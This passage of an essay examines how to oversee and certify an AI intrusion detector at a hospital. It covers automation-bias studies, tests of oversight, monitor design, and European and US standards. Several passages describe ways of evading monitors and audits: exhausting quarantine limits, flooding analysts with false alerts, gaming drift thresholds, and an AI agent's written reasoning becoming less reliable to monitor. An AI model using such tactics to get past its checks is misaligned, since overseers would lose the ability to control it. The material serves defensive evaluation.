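Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many participants in the other studies were paid online workers with little reason to check the advice.

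In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Good advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29 of 560 assessments, while wrong advice overturned a correct one in 38, or about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more common.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets were less prone to this. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%), and they took the survey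 three years after the public did.

These low rates are hard to compare with Bono's 46%. The medical study's 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so people must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. More importantly, the medical experts and cadets committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, whereas Bono's analysts saw the verdict while forming their own view.

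The hospital can have an analyst record a judgement on each of a random sample of the detector's decisions before seeing the detector's score. This takes time, so it would not suit every alert. Ghanem recommends the practice wherever a person has to approve an action.

Making checks easier may help too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Security analysts' checks often take a lot of effort. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes research in a security operations centre, where a company's analysts review its alerts. The researchers saw analysts repeatedly gather evidence from several systems for a single decision. They built an AI assistant that collects the evidence and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst.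 This saves work, though a convincing draft could create the same bias as a verdict.

Too many alerts can overwhelm even careful analysts, a problem known as alert fatigue. *CORTEX* cites the breach at the retailer Target, where security products raised alerts that got lost among the others.

### Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies

Policies often require human oversight without any evidence that people can provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people cannot perform the functions the policies assign to them. One practical reason, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers have many cases to review and little time. If Green is right, requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look safe without making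 it safer.

The experiments support a narrower version of this criticism. People do catch some errors, and experts who form their own view first seem to do considerably better. But the results vary too much to assume a detection rate for a human overseer. A policy that relies on a human overseer should require the organisation to measure how many of the machine's mistakes that person catches under her normal working conditions.

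### Testing oversight in practice

To measure this, the hospital has to create problems deliberately. Five kinds of test cover different parts of the system:

| Test | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Make the detector request a quarantine of the laboratory server, then stop its regular signal | Whether the monitor blocks the request and switches to the fallback, and how quickly |
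| Seeded attack | Copy dummy patient files out of the network slowly over several nights | Whether anyone notices, and after how much data |
| Seeded wrong verdict | Put a known attack in the analysts' queue with a low score | Share of these cases that analysts catch |
| Shutdown drill | Tell the night shift, without warning, to stop the detector | Time until new quarantines stop and staff can use the affected computers |
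| Independent red team | Pay outside specialists to reach a critical server | Whether they succeed, and how long they go unnoticed |

Fault injection suits the simple monitor because its rules have definite right answers. The evaluator should also test the rules in combination, since rules that work separately can fail together. One such test is to send six quarantine requests before the network equipment has confirmed the first.

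Measuring a detection rate with seeded cases takes many of them. By the formula for failure-free tests, analysts would have to catch 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of such cases. At two cases a week, that takes about seven months. A hospital that seeds one case a year learns almost nothing about its detection rate, although even one failure can expose a broken procedure.

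The seeded cases also have to look real. If they always come from the same test computer, analysts will learn to recognise it. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the seeded cases so that the hospital does not report a test to the police. The hospital should never let analysts dismiss a suspicious event because it might be a test.

Routine records provide another check. If one in ten of the detector's quarantines is wrong, an analyst who reviews 200 of them should overrule about 20. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing its decisions. However, overruling the right number is not enough, because an analyst could overrule 20 correct quarantines and approve all the wrong ones.

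A red team can test the whole system, including how people and programs affect each other. The team should know the monitor's rules, since a determined attacker may find them out. For example, it could trigger five harmless quarantines to use up the hourly limit, or produce hundreds of false alerts before the real attack. The vendor should not choose the team or edit its report. The hospital should repeat the exercise as attack tools improve.

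Developers reported in 2026 that monitoring a model's written reasoning had become less dependable. Tests of AI agents should therefore check what the agent did, using records it cannot alter.

### Who certifies the monitor?

If the detector needs a monitor, the monitor seems to need one too, because monitors also contain errors. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes monitors that check whether a program's surroundings meet the assumptions in its safety argument. These monitors needed a second verification step to ensure that an alarm corresponded to a real violation, partly because the software that delivers inputs can change their format.

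The usual reply is that the chain can end with a monitor simple enough to verify completely. This works well for the hospital's limits on quarantines, but less well when the danger is hard to recognise. *Certified Control* (2021) describes three properties that a monitor for a self-driving car should have: it should be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively), tolerant (it does not intervene needlessly) and sensitive (it does not miss real dangers). A simple obstacle sensor may be verifiable, but telling a pedestrian from a harmless reflection seems to require complex software, often a neural network. The designer can then have any two of the properties but not all three.

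The same is true of missed intrusions. A rule that flags any computer sending more than 50 gigabytes at night is easy to verify, but it would also flag backups and miss a thief who takes one gigabyte a night. A second learned model might do better on both counts, but nobody could verify it, so the evaluator would have to measure how often the two models fail together. *Certified Control* points out that such a monitor can still be useful, but it cannot guarantee safety by itself.

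The reply can also fail for a monitor with simple code if that code depends on something unreliable. Suppose the list of critical servers identifies them by network address, and an administrator gives the laboratory server a new address without updating the list. The program still behaves as the evaluator proved it would, but it no longer protects the server. Fault injection on the live system would reveal this problem, which another proof of the same program would miss.

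A proof also cannot establish that the rule was the right one. If the hospital left its blood bank's server off the list, the monitor would follow the rule and let the detector disconnect it. Another program could compare the list with an inventory of equipment, but someone who knows the hospital still has to decide which machines it cannot do without. Ghanem therefore gives authority over the specification to a named person who is independent of the team that builds or operates the models. That person can also make mistakes, but can ask the blood bank's staff what they need and correct the list.

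## How standards and certificates deal with AI after deployment

The hospital can test its own monitor, but it cannot see how closely the vendor watches the detector at other customers' sites. Standards, laws and certificates could help by setting out what vendors and customers must do once a product is in use. In 2019 Taddeo and colleagues objected that standards for AI neglected control. European organisations have since written several sets of rules for AI after deployment, but most are voluntary or do not apply yet.

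### Logs that nobody has to read

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually called EN 304 223, is a European standard for protecting AI systems from attack. ETSI is one of Europe's official standards organisations, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. For the intrusion detector, the vendor is the "developer" in ETSI's terms, and the hospital is the "system operator" because it runs the detector on its own network.

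In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Most of the provisions on monitoring are recommendations:

| Provision | Who it applies to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Log system and user actions | Operator | Shall |
| Analyse the logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour | Operator | Should |
| Monitor internal states where this helps against threats | Operator and developer | Should |
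| Monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes | Operator and developer | Should |
| Treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests | Developer | Should |

An assessor must fail a hospital that keeps no logs, but can only criticise one that records all 48,000 daily decisions and never reads them. Meeting these provisions therefore shows that investigators could reconstruct an attack afterwards, but not that anyone would notice it at the time.

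This is understandable, because ETSI wrote a baseline for every kind of AI system, including a small firm's chatbot, and analysing logs costs far more than storing them. But a hospital that lets a detector disconnect computers automatically needs more than a baseline.

Some compulsory provisions apply after deployment. Developers must repeat their checks on data whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which would probably cover the detector's monthly retraining. They must also publish cryptographic fingerprints of the model components they supply, so customers can check what they have installed. Building in the means for human oversight is only recommended, but an organisation that counts oversight as one of its risk controls must design, verify and maintain technical measures to support it.

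The rules on retesting are harder to interpret. Developers must put every model they release through a security assessment, and the vendor releases a new model every month. Yet ETSI only recommends new tests after major updates and does not define "major". One assessor might demand a full set of tests every month, while another might accept one set a year.

A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess systems against the standard, but in January 2026 Wired-Gov described it as still in development. Without a shared method, two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same detector.

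### Continuous auditing step by step

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008, describes a method for checking repeatedly, and mostly automatically, whether an AI system still meets its requirements. When it announced the method, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining.

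The method has six steps:

1. **Scoping.** The provider, usually the vendor, lists the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to the system. If they conflict, legal obligations come first.
2. **Translation into thresholds.** The provider identifies the risks behind each requirement and chooses something measurable, a threshold, a way of measuring it and how often to do so. It records these choices in a file that programs can read.
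3. **Evidence gathering.** Programs collect logs, model weights and samples of data, and calculate the measurements. They do this at the chosen intervals and whenever the provider deploys a new model.
4. **Analysis.** A program compares each measurement with its threshold and records any failures.
5. **Status updates.** The program produces a report that links each result to the evidence and the original requirement, and the system's conformity status changes if necessary.
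6. **Follow-up.** The provider corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

The second step is the hardest because a requirement like "the detector must resist manipulation" is too vague for a program to check. The vendor might replace it with a requirement that every new model flag at least 95% of 200 recorded attacks, some of them altered to avoid detection. A program can check this narrower requirement, but it covers only attacks that somebody has recorded or thought of.

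ETSI assumes that organisations can turn the standards and ethical guidelines they select into measurements for any type of AI system. This is optimistic for a detector, because nobody can specify its most important property exactly. A report in which every measurement passes could mislead readers if it leaves out what matters most.

### Drift in figures

ETSI illustrates the method with an invented company that forecasts the next week's sales for an online shop. The forecasts become unreliable if customers start to behave differently from those in the training data. Every day, and after each deployment, a program compares recent data with the training data using the population stability index (PSI). The usual formula is

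PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of the training data in group i and aᵢ is the share of the recent data in the same group. The index is 0 if all the shares are the same. If discounted goods rose from 30% of orders to 55%, and the only other group was full-price goods, the index would be about 0.26.

By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate stable data, values from 0.1 to 0.25 moderate drift, and higher values major drift. The company sets its threshold at 0.20. In the first week of August 2025, the index reaches 0.27 after three consecutive days above the threshold. Under the report of 7 August, the system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and update how it scales the inputs.

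The same threshold would work badly for the detector. When the hospital moves its backups to the cloud, large night-time transfers rise from 0.1% to 2% of decisions. With only two groups, these transfers and everything else, the index is

(0.02 − 0.001) ln(0.02 / 0.001) + (0.98 − 0.999) ln(0.98 / 0.999) ≈ 0.057.

The data count as stable by the rule of thumb, but the change makes the detector about 17 times less reliable, because the detector makes most of its mistakes on these transfers. The index would not pass 0.20 until these transfers made up about 5% of decisions, and by then the failure rate would be more than 40 times the original. The index measures how much the data have changed but not how much the change affects reliability, so the vendor would do better to set a separate limit for each type of traffic on which the detector performs poorly.

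The correction might not suit the detector either. Retraining on recent data makes sense if shoppers have changed their habits, but if an intruder caused the change, retraining teaches the detector to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

In the example, nothing stops the forecasting system between 7 and 15 August. A week of poor forecasts might leave a shop with too much stock. A detector in the same position could keep quarantining healthy computers for eight days, unless the hospital had its own monitor that could intervene.

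### Who declares that a system conforms

ETSI allows three arrangements, and "conformant" means something different in each:

| Arrangement | Who judges the evidence | Who declares the result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider |
| Third-party assessment | An independent organisation | Usually that organisation, in an opinion or report |
| Certification | An accredited certification body | The certification body, in a certificate |

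The responsible party issues a conformity status if the measurements meet their thresholds, and revokes or adjusts it if they do not. A certification body could connect its own systems to the stream of evidence and automatically renew or revoke what ETSI calls a "living certificate". The provider would be liable for supplying genuine evidence, and the certification body for judging it impartially and correctly.

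This would suit the detector better than a certificate for one fixed version. Each new model would trigger new measurements, so the certificate could stay current without months of re-evaluation. It can also cover components from other companies. If the vendor rented a language model to summarise alerts, its programs could automatically check the supplier's conformity status. The hospital would then depend on the supplier's thresholds as well as the vendor's.

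Automatic revocation can take a certificate away from a detector that still meets the required detection rate. Suppose a detector has a true detection rate of 95% and must flag at least 190 of 200 attacks in a fresh random sample each month. It would fail about four months in ten by chance. ETSI asks providers to identify sources of uncertainty in their measurements, but a customer who sees only a yes-or-no status may not learn of that uncertainty. The vendor could test with more attacks to measure the rate more precisely, or the certification body could require a second failure before revoking the certificate. Waiting for a second failure would leave customers with a faulty detector for longer.

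### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or act as safety components in the electricity supply. Four of its articles matter most after deployment:

| Article | Duty of the provider | What it would mean for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and bring it safely to a stop | Analysts can lift any quarantine, and stopping the detector does not leave computers cut off |
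| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Maintain an appropriate level of each throughout the system's life | The vendor protects against poisoned data and adversarial inputs, and may need a fallback |
| 43, conformity assessment | Check conformity before sale, and again after a substantial modification | The vendor has to decide which retrained models need a new assessment |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | The vendor gathers confirmed mistakes from its customers |

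Under Article 14, the provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not prevent it.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components in critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An outside body, known as a notified body, has a role mainly in remote identification and other uses of biometric data, and in products that already need outside assessment under other laws.

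Article 43 is more flexible about learning systems than traditional certification is. If a system continues to learn after it is sold, changes that the provider planned and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The detector's vendor could describe its monthly retraining in advance and set limits on how much the results may change. The value of the assessment would then depend on those limits and on whether anyone checked that they were met.

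Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system well enough to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements, but not around the clock. ETSI presents continuous auditing as one way to meet the Act's aims but acknowledges that the Act does not explicitly require it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws already cover.

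Even then, these duties would probably not apply to the intrusion detector. The Act treats safety components in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, but Recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret a law. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security. It therefore leaves out much of what most concerned Taddeo and colleagues, who wanted the strictest monitoring in national security, defence and critical infrastructure.

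### The draft cybersecurity standard for AI

Article 15 does not specify what an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity is. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard to supply the detail, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026). It covers data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in models. For each, it has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem.

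Two of the definitions are relevant to monitoring. Detection means identifying attacks through monitoring, analysis of the system's behaviour or deviations from expected operation. A control is a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack. The hospital's limit of five quarantines an hour would be a control, because it limits the damage from an attack without identifying the attack.

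CEN-CENELEC also says that following the standard would not guarantee security against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but an assessor would have to judge whether the justification is good enough.

The draft went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026, and DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) gives 15 July as the deadline for public comments in Germany. As of June, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the final version on 12 January 2027. The standard would have legal effect under the AI Act only after the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that followed it would then be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

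The formal vote on another standard for the Act, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), closed on 11 June 2026. A standard on logging, still in draft, is part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* series, so the vocabulary of trust that Taddeo and colleagues disliked remains in use.

The draft cybersecurity standard can also apply to systems that are not high-risk. The detector's vendor could follow it voluntarily, and a hospital could make that a condition of purchase.

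### The Cyber Resilience Act and the Cybersecurity Act

For the detector, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may matter more than the AI Act. It covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks, whether or not they contain AI. It lists intrusion detection systems among the important products that need an outside assessment or a suitable European certificate. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act will apply from 11 December 2027.

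Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates that standard to 18 November.

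It is less clear how these duties apply to learned models. In ordinary software, a vulnerability is usually a flaw that the vendor can repair. Traffic that a detector misjudges could also reveal a vulnerability, since an attacker who finds it can exploit the error, but every learned detector misjudges some traffic. Requiring vendors to report every successful evasion might flood the authorities, but if vendors never had to report evasions, some of the most serious weaknesses in AI products would go unreported. A workable rule might require a report when one method reliably defeats the detector at several customers.

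The EU is also revising its Cybersecurity Act, the law behind its voluntary certification schemes. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) reports that the Commission's January 2026 proposal would keep voluntary certification but bar high-risk suppliers from obtaining certificates. Mondaq's *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2* adds that authorities would have to withdraw any certificates these suppliers already hold.

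The original proposal identified high-risk suppliers largely by their links to countries that the Commission considered a cybersecurity concern. Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* reported that in late November 2026, after objections from China, the EU dropped the power to designate whole countries but kept the rest of the reform. Without that power, authorities would have to judge suppliers case by case.

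De Lara points out in *Securing Europe Without Sacrificing Regulatory Certainty* that the revision would make certification depend partly on whether a supplier is trustworthy, not only on whether its product is secure. This makes some sense when nobody can rule out a backdoor by inspecting a model. But ownership is weak evidence about a particular product, since a vendor with no suspicious foreign links can still train its detector on poisoned data. De Lara also warns that vague criteria could discourage investment.

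### Guidance in the United States and a commercial certificate

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a less legal approach in December 2025, when it published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The draft adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, so it addresses both roles that AI has in a product like the detector. It offers guidance for managing risks but does not set tests that a product can pass.

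In August 2025, NIST proposed a more specific set of documents called control overlays. Each overlay selects and adapts security controls from an existing catalogue for one type of AI system, such as a predictive model or an agent. US federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, so an overlay could affect what they ask of vendors even without a new AI law.

Companies can often be certified today against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. The British Standards Institution and other certification bodies sell audits against it. An auditor checks whether the company has assessed its risks, assigned responsibilities and put its chosen controls into practice. The company selects these controls from a catalogue, which includes monitoring systems in operation and keeping event logs, and must justify any it leaves out. Certificates normally last three years,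 with at least one follow-up audit a year.

The certificate covers the company's management system, not the detector. An auditor might confirm that the vendor has a procedure for testing each monthly model and that staff followed it in the cases she sampled. She would not normally attack the detector or measure how many intruders it misses. ETSI explains that management systems deal with the broad processes around AI, while continuous auditing deals with a particular system. A hospital could use the certificate as some evidence that the vendor keeps its commitments, but would still need separate evidence about the detector.

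### Objections to continuing certification

Continuous auditing would be expensive for small firms. ETSI expects a provider to have reliable monitoring infrastructure, staff who understand both AI and auditing, a training programme and a named owner for the risks of each system. If this cost £200,000 a year, a vendor with 20 customers would have to charge each of them £10,000 a year to cover it, while a vendor with 1,000 customers could charge £200. The rules could therefore drive small vendors out of the market even if their detectors were better.

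Some of these costs can be shared or avoided. A provider can reuse its methods for similar systems, and public bodies can offer free help. The Spanish AI agency AESIA, for example, has published a non-binding introductory guide to conformity assessment under the AI Act. A small vendor could also reduce what it has to monitor by selling a detector that only sends alerts. Exempting small vendors from monitoring would be worse, because hospitals face attacks regardless of their vendor's size.

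A more serious objection is that the provider chooses its own thresholds. In another of ETSI's examples, an assistant that summarises customer support messages must not include readable personal data in its answers or logs. Because scanning programs raise false alarms, the provider allows apparent leaks in up to 0.5% of the outputs and log entries it scans. The program finds them in 0.3%, so the system is "conformant". At that rate, 30 of every 10,000 outputs and log entries would appear to contain personal data, in addition to any leaks the scanner missed.

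The argument for letting providers set their own thresholds is that they know their systems best. They have to justify each threshold by the system's use and risks, and interested parties approve the method before the checks begin. In certification, the auditing party also verifies or accepts the provider's choices. But the provider identifies the interested parties, and in self-assessment it is its own auditor. Common Criteria has a similar weakness, since the vendor chooses which security functions to claim. Thresholds set for a whole type of product would be harder to manipulate, and ETSI expects that future European standards may include some.

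Even a sensible threshold can lose its value once a vendor works towards it. The population stability index compares recent data with the training data, so a vendor that retrains every month on recent traffic will usually get a low score, whether or not the detector still catches intruders. The vendor could also lower the score by combining small groups of traffic into larger ones. An auditor can make this harder by choosing the groups, changing some measurements without notice and running secret attacks. The auditor needs to replace those attacks regularly, because a vendor that sees its results every month will learn what is in the test.

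Auditors also need access to good evidence. Even certification bodies judge evidence that the vendor supplies. A dishonest vendor could leave out bad results, and an intruder who controlled the vendor's systems could send the auditor a stream of normal-looking data. The most useful records are often at the hospital, which may be unwilling or legally unable to share them. The vendor could send totals instead of raw records, but then the auditor could not check individual cases.

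The AI Act gives notified bodies stronger powers. They can examine a provider's training and testing data and, in some circumstances, the model itself. Those powers do not help where the provider assesses itself. For the detector, a practical compromise would be for the auditor to plant a few test attacks at consenting hospitals and compare what happened with the vendor's report.

ETSI divides liability for the evidence and the decision between the provider and the certification body, but doesn't tell the customer what to do when a system loses its status. Suppose the hospital's detector becomes non-conformant on a Friday evening. If the hospital switches it off, intruders may go undetected over the weekend. If the hospital leaves it on and a wrongful quarantine delays a patient's treatment, a court might ask why the hospital ignored the warning.

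A contract could settle this in advance. For example, if the detector lost its status, the contract could require an analyst to approve every quarantine until the vendor explained the failure, and could require the vendor to pay for the extra staff. The hospital's monitor could make the change automatically, but then an attacker who could make the detector fail its audit could also disable automatic quarantine. The hospital should therefore distinguish a failed measurement from a late report, and confirm a sudden loss of status with the vendor through a separate channel.

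### How close the rules come to constant monitoring

The current rules ask for less than the constant monitoring that Taddeo and colleagues wanted, or for something different:

| Rules | Monitoring after deployment | Power to intervene | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 proposal | Constant comparison with a copy | Required | None |
| EN 304 223 | Logs required, analysis recommended | Mostly recommended | Voluntary |
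| TS 104 008 | Automated checks at intervals the provider chooses | Not required, but failures affect the conformity status | Voluntary |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Lifelong collection and analysis of performance data | Required | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Handling and reporting of vulnerabilities | No general duty to let a person override decisions | Partly in force, mostly from December 2027 |

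None of these rules requires a copy of the system. This may not be a weakness, because a comparison with a copy can miss a lot. Automated checks against a fixed set of attacks might find more problems at a lower cost. The more important gap is that the rules with the most detailed monitoring have no legal force, and those that require human intervention probably do not apply to the detector.

Trust also remains an aim. ETSI names "stakeholder trust" as one of the three principles of continuous auditing, along with ongoing conformity and adaptability. It expects customers, regulators and the public to gain confidence from regular reports backed by evidence. EN 304 223 doesn't make trust an explicit goal, yet its monitoring requirements are weaker. This counts against the 2019 paper's claim that standards meant to elicit trust give up monitoring.

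The paper's concern about control still applies. The hospital can use a daily report to check whether the detector met its thresholds, but the report doesn't give analysts a way to lift a quarantine. A hospital that received a good report every morning but couldn't intervene would still be delegating without control, which is trust in Taddeo's sense. A certification scheme for detectors could address this by testing the stop procedure and quarantine limits in the same cycle as the detection rate, and by treating a failed shutdown test as seriously as a missed attack.
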